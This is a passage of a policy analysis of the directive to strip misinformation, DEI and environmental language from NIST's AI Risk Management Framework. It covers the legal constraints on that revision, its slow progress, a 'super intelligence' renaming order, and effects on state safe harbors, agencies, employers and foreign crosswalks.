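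To get a number like that, an evaluator has to decide which claims are party narratives and then recognize them in a model's answers. The evaluator could do this using official Chinese publications, without judging whether the claims were true. But CAISI did make a judgment about truth when it described the narratives as inaccurate and misleading. A chatbot that repeats a false party line to an American user, without anyone intending to mislead, comes very close to what NIST's Generative AI Profile calls misinformation.

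The two projects do differ. The party is a foreign government, whereas the January order on censorship protects the speech of American citizens. China also requires AI outputs to follow official ideology, so a test of Chinese models can reveal deliberate steering by a state. The danger that officials will favor their own side is greatest on domestic questions. Brookings describes how Missouri's attorney general wrote to four American technology companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump last of five presidents on antisemitism. He accused the chatbots of disregarding "objective historical facts", but a ranking of presidents is largely a matter of opinion.

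These differences are good reasons for CAISI to start with Chinese models. They don't support the claim that judging false content is too political for NIST, since CAISI is part of NIST and has now done it and published a score. CAISI only measured the models and didn't order anyone to change them, but the suggestions in the Generative AI Profile are voluntary too. A more even-handed evaluation would test every model on the narratives of several governments, including the American one.

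### Who defended the directive

Almost all the public comment on the directive came from critics. CSET judged the early reaction to the whole plan largely positive, but people who praised the plan tended not to mention the deletions. Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the larger roles for NIST and CAISI. Jason Oxman, head of the technology trade group ITI, praised the plan's support for energy, exports and adoption. Neither mentioned the deletions in the statements that Government Executive quoted. Companies that had helped write the AI RMF may have seen little to gain from arguing publicly about three terms.

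Although R Street supports the plan's light regulation and dislikes what it calls "woke AI" laws in the states, it found it unclear what the directive was targeting. It advised NIST to get definitions of the terms before deciding whether they belong in the framework, and warned that their meaning could shift from one administration to the next. It also misread the framework slightly. It took the DEI language as a way to assess models' training data and outputs, but both mentions are about who does the work. R Street considered state laws on algorithmic discrimination the more serious problem.

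Members of Congress seem to have said little about the directive specifically. The House Science Committee's briefing paper mentions it without really defending it.

Ball has said little about the directive. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview after he left the White House, he described the drafting at length without discussing it. His closest remark was that earlier government strategies mostly just listed dangers such as "misinformation and bias". He said he sought agencies' approval by sending each group of recommendations to the agencies it named, so the Department of Commerce saw nearly the whole plan. He also said no agency's leadership was surprised by the result. Commerce, which is NIST's parent department, therefore presumably saw the directive before the public did, and either agreed to it or failed to stop it.

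Civil rights and digital rights groups have meanwhile kept asking NIST to do the opposite. In March 2026, the privacy group EPIC and 17 other organizations commented on NIST's draft guidance for automated tests of language models (EPIC, 2026). They praised the effort to create consistent standards and asked NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement.

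## How the revision is proceeding and whom it affects

By early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the directive, NIST doesn't seem to have published a draft of the revised AI RMF, opened a comment period or said when it will finish. Its public statements consist of a few lines on two websites. In June, the notice of a revision was still on NIST's main page for the framework. In August, NIST's resource center had a slightly longer notice, which added that a revised version "is in progress" and that pages on the site may change as new versions come out. NIST doesn't say in either notice how much text it means to change.

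Sixteen months is a long time for a narrow revision. NIST wrote the original framework in about eighteen months, with a first draft ready for discussion after eight. Nothing NIST has published establishes the reason for the delay. NIST might be rewriting more than the White House asked for, officials might disagree about how far to go, or it might just be that nobody considers the job urgent.

NIST is still building on version 1.0. In April 2026 it proposed a profile that would apply the framework to operators of critical infrastructure, and it would have to adjust that profile if it changed the Core. On 7 August it released a draft guide to testing AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until 6 October. NIST introduced the guide by pointing out that the AI RMF calls for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), so it presumably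 expects that part of the framework to survive.

NIST has also kept asking the public for advice. More than 400 people took part in its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, according to NIST's bulletin of 2 November. The work on incidents came from the same AI Action Plan as the directive. A week after that bulletin, NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against machine learning systems, with comments open until 18 December. If NIST published a revised AI RMF without first releasing a draft for comment, it would depart from its recent practice, although it might regard a few deletions as an editorial correction.

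### What the 2020 act requires

The National AI Initiative Act's instructions to NIST are now in section 278h-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Under subsection (c), NIST's director must work with outside public and private organizations, including the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, to develop "and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework.

The act does not require public comment on the framework. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires agencies to take comments before they issue binding rules, but the AI RMF is voluntary. NIST's drafts and workshops in 2021 and 2022 were therefore customary, not legally required, and it could skip them this time. The act does require NIST to collaborate but doesn't specify how much, so a few meetings with companies and the two named agencies might be enough.

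The act requires the framework to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. Congress listed "fairness" and "bias" among them, but not misinformation, workforce diversity or the environment. NIST could therefore delete the opening of GOVERN 3, on workforce DEI, and MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, without conflicting with the list. Deleting all of section 3.7, which explains fairness and three kinds of bias, would conflict with the list unless NIST moved the definitions elsewhere in the framework.

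MEASURE 2.11, which covers testing for fairness and bias, is a harder case. In subsection (a), Congress told NIST to support technical standards and guidelines "by which to test for bias" in training data and applications. But this duty is part of NIST's general mission, and the act doesn't require the framework to contain the tests, so NIST could argue that a separate publication is enough. That argument would be a bit strained, because the framework must also provide practices for assessing trustworthiness, which under the act includes fairness and bias.

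The act rules out the most extreme version of the broad reading and leaves NIST free to do most of the rest. It would also be hard to enforce in court, because judges normally review agency actions that have legal consequences, and an edit to voluntary guidance has few. Congress has more practical tools, such as hearings and NIST's budget.

Congress could also write protections into law, but no bill seems to fix the text of version 1.0 or list passages that NIST must keep. The most relevant proposal is a bill that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in May 2026 to require federal agencies to use the AI RMF (Lieu, 2026). An amendment Lieu submitted in August 2025, which the U.S. House of Representatives posted online, defines the framework as NIST AI 100-1 "or any successor document." A law with that definition would require agencies to use whatever NIST published next,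 even if it lacked the deleted passages.

### The digital identity guidelines

NIST has already faced a similar choice with its digital identity guidelines, which cover how organizations check that people online are who they claim to be. It released the final version in August 2025, days after the directive. Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* reported that the update took four years, two drafts and 6,000 public comments. The drafts used the word "equity" more than 30 times, but the final text doesn't use it. The table of contents now refers to "customer experience" where the drafts had sections on equity and usability.

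NIST did keep advice on measuring how well identity systems perform. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads digital identity work in NIST's applied cybersecurity division, said organizations should ask how many people succeed, how many fail and why. Such measurements matter for fairness because some identity tools work less well for people with darker skin, as Route Fifty noted.

In this episode, NIST dropped a politically unwelcome word but kept related technical advice, which is some evidence that the revision of the AI RMF will be fairly narrow. The advice may still be weaker without the word. As with the résumé screener's accuracy, an overall failure rate can hide a large gap between groups. An analyst who reports only the overall rate will miss such a gap, but would probably find it by asking why people fail.

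The comparison has other limits. "Equity" had appeared only in drafts, not in the previous guidelines from 2017, so no organization had built a program on a final text that contained it. Organizations have used the AI RMF's wording since 2023. The White House also named the AI RMF in its directive, which leaves NIST less discretion.

Both drafts contained the word, so commenters could not respond to a draft without it. A comment period on the AI RMF would likewise give the public a say on the deletions only if NIST made them in the draft.

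### The "super intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory official material. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order applies going forward and doesn't alter technical documents that agencies have already issued. Version 1.0 of the AI RMF can therefore keep its title and wording.

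The order doesn't change which systems the framework covers, either. As Jennifer Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?*, it uses the existing legal definition of AI. The National Institutes of Health reprinted that statutory definition in *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), with "[Super]" in place of "Artificial."

A revised AI RMF would be a new document, so the order would presumably apply to it. NIST's November draft on attacks is about "SI systems" and is numbered SP 2400-102, which puts it in a different series from the previous edition, NIST AI 100-2 (2025). If NIST treats the AI RMF the same way, the next version may be a "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework" with a number other than AI 100-1. The renaming would also change far more words than a narrow reading of the directive would require, because version 1.0 contains "AI" hundreds of times.

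Agencies don't all apply the order in the same way. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department extended it to emails, speeches and job titles but preserved legal language and historical records. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, *Newsweek*, 2026) reports that both the old and new terms appear on several departments' websites. NIST might keep the framework's old name for continuity, but that could be awkward because the president has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

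The order could eventually affect the 2020 act as well. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to existing statutes. Wiley expects these proposals to extend to the National AI Initiative Act and the laws that authorize NIST's AI standards work. If Congress amended section 278h-1 to change its terminology, it could also change the requirements on fairness and bias. According to Giella, Lieu doubts that Congress will adopt the new term.

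### State safe harbors

Some states have given the AI RMF legal weight it lacks under federal law. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, written for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes how state legislatures increasingly point companies toward voluntary frameworks such as the AI RMF and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Some state laws include a safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it follows a named framework.

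The effect of NIST's edits on a state's safe harbor depends on which version of the framework the law cites. If the law refers to the "latest version," each federal edit changes what the safe harbor requires without a vote in the state. If it refers to version 1.0, neither NIST's deletions nor any improvements it makes affect the safe harbor. Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity safe harbor takes a middle course by giving companies a year to adapt after a listed framework changes.

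Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives a company a defense if the company discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognized framework. The Texas legislature had no regular session in 2026, so this wording has probably not changed.

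The Texas defense refers to the Profile, which the footnote to the AI Action Plan's directive doesn't cite. If NIST revised only the AI RMF, the defense would stay as it is. If NIST also removed the Profile's 73 actions on information integrity, a company could substantially comply with the Profile while doing much less about false content and the provenance of its data.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI referred to the AI RMF itself, again in its "latest version," alongside ISO 42001 and comparable frameworks. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Following one of the frameworks helped a company show that its risk management program was reasonable, and could support a defense if the company found and fixed a violation. On the broad reading, NIST's edits would have left a law against discrimination relying on a framework that no longer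 recommended testing for it. The damage would have been limited because the law separately required impact assessments that covered discrimination. Colorado later postponed the law from February to June 2026 to leave time for changes, so companies should check the current text before relying on these provisions.

In states with a "latest version" clause, a company that followed everything in version 1.0 would still comply if the revision only made deletions, because it would also have followed everything in the shorter version. The deletions would mainly help companies that do the minimum, and consumers who deal with those companies would lose some protection.

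A new title could also cause trouble, because both state laws name NIST's documents by titles that begin with "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework." A court would probably accept a "Super Intelligence" edition as the latest version, but a lawyer could argue otherwise. Lieu's phrase "any successor document" avoids this problem. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does.

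### Federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office set minimum practices, including testing before use and human oversight, for federal agencies' high-impact uses of AI. Changing the AI RMF wouldn't change those requirements, but it would change the advice an agency might consult when deciding how to meet them.

Lieu's bill would make the framework matter much more to agencies. But in 2024 a bipartisan House task force that Lieu co-led said the framework sets only a "theoretical baseline" and "is not a standards document," according to FedScoop. The task force suggested that NIST consider profiles for specific federal systems. Agencies required to use the AI RMF would still have to choose their own tests and thresholds, and they would have less guidance on fairness if NIST removed MEASURE 2.11.

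### Companies and the law on discrimination

Companies that use the AI RMF can keep using version 1.0. It is a government publication without US copyright, so anyone may copy it, and NIST can't recall it. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House committee that NIST's AI guidance contains many recommendations "that we actually follow," News From The States reported. Such a company could leave its program unchanged after the revision unless a contract or state law required the newest version.

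The practical work would be in updating cross-references to the framework. Adrian Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (November 2026) matches a set of AI controls to each of the framework's 72 outcomes. At the level of control he chose, 47 outcomes had a direct match and 25 a partial one. A narrow revision would barely affect a list like this. On the broad reading, NIST might delete MEASURE 2.11 and 2.12 and renumber 2.13 as 2.11. A company's existing records would then list evidence for one outcome under another's number. NIST could prevent this by retiring the old numbers, as it did when it revised its Cybersecurity Framework in 2024.

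Companies must also still follow anti-discrimination law if NIST deletes material from the framework. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It also covers hiring practices that disproportionately exclude a group without good business reason, even if the employer didn't intend this. In April 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing liability for unintentional discrimination. The order can't repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue.

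The hypothetical résumé screener from earlier shows why an employer might keep testing. It shortlisted 38% of the men and 30% of the women, so women's selection rate was 79% of men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% is generally evidence of adverse impact. The rule isn't conclusive, and the company could try to show that its screener was job-related. It would be in a much better position if it had found the difference itself before a rejected applicant's lawyer raised it.

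### Foreign standards bodies

NIST designed the AI RMF to be compatible with related work abroad. It lists translations of the framework and "crosswalks," tables that match the framework's contents to those of other standards and guidelines. For example, Singapore's government worked with NIST on a crosswalk to AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI, and another crosswalk covers Japan's guidelines for business.

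Deleting text from the NIST framework could leave blanks in these tables, though it wouldn't change any foreign standard. AI Verify's principles include fairness and "societal and environmental well-being." On the broad reading of the directive, Singapore would have to match those principles to much vaguer passages, keep the crosswalk to version 1.0, or leave the entries empty. A multinational that used the crosswalk to satisfy both frameworks with one set of tests would have to do some of the matching itself.

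The 2020 act calls for NIST to align the framework with international standards "as appropriate," which leaves it considerable discretion. NIST took its definition of sustainability from a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. If NIST removes the definition from the framework, companies that follow the international documents will still find it in that report.
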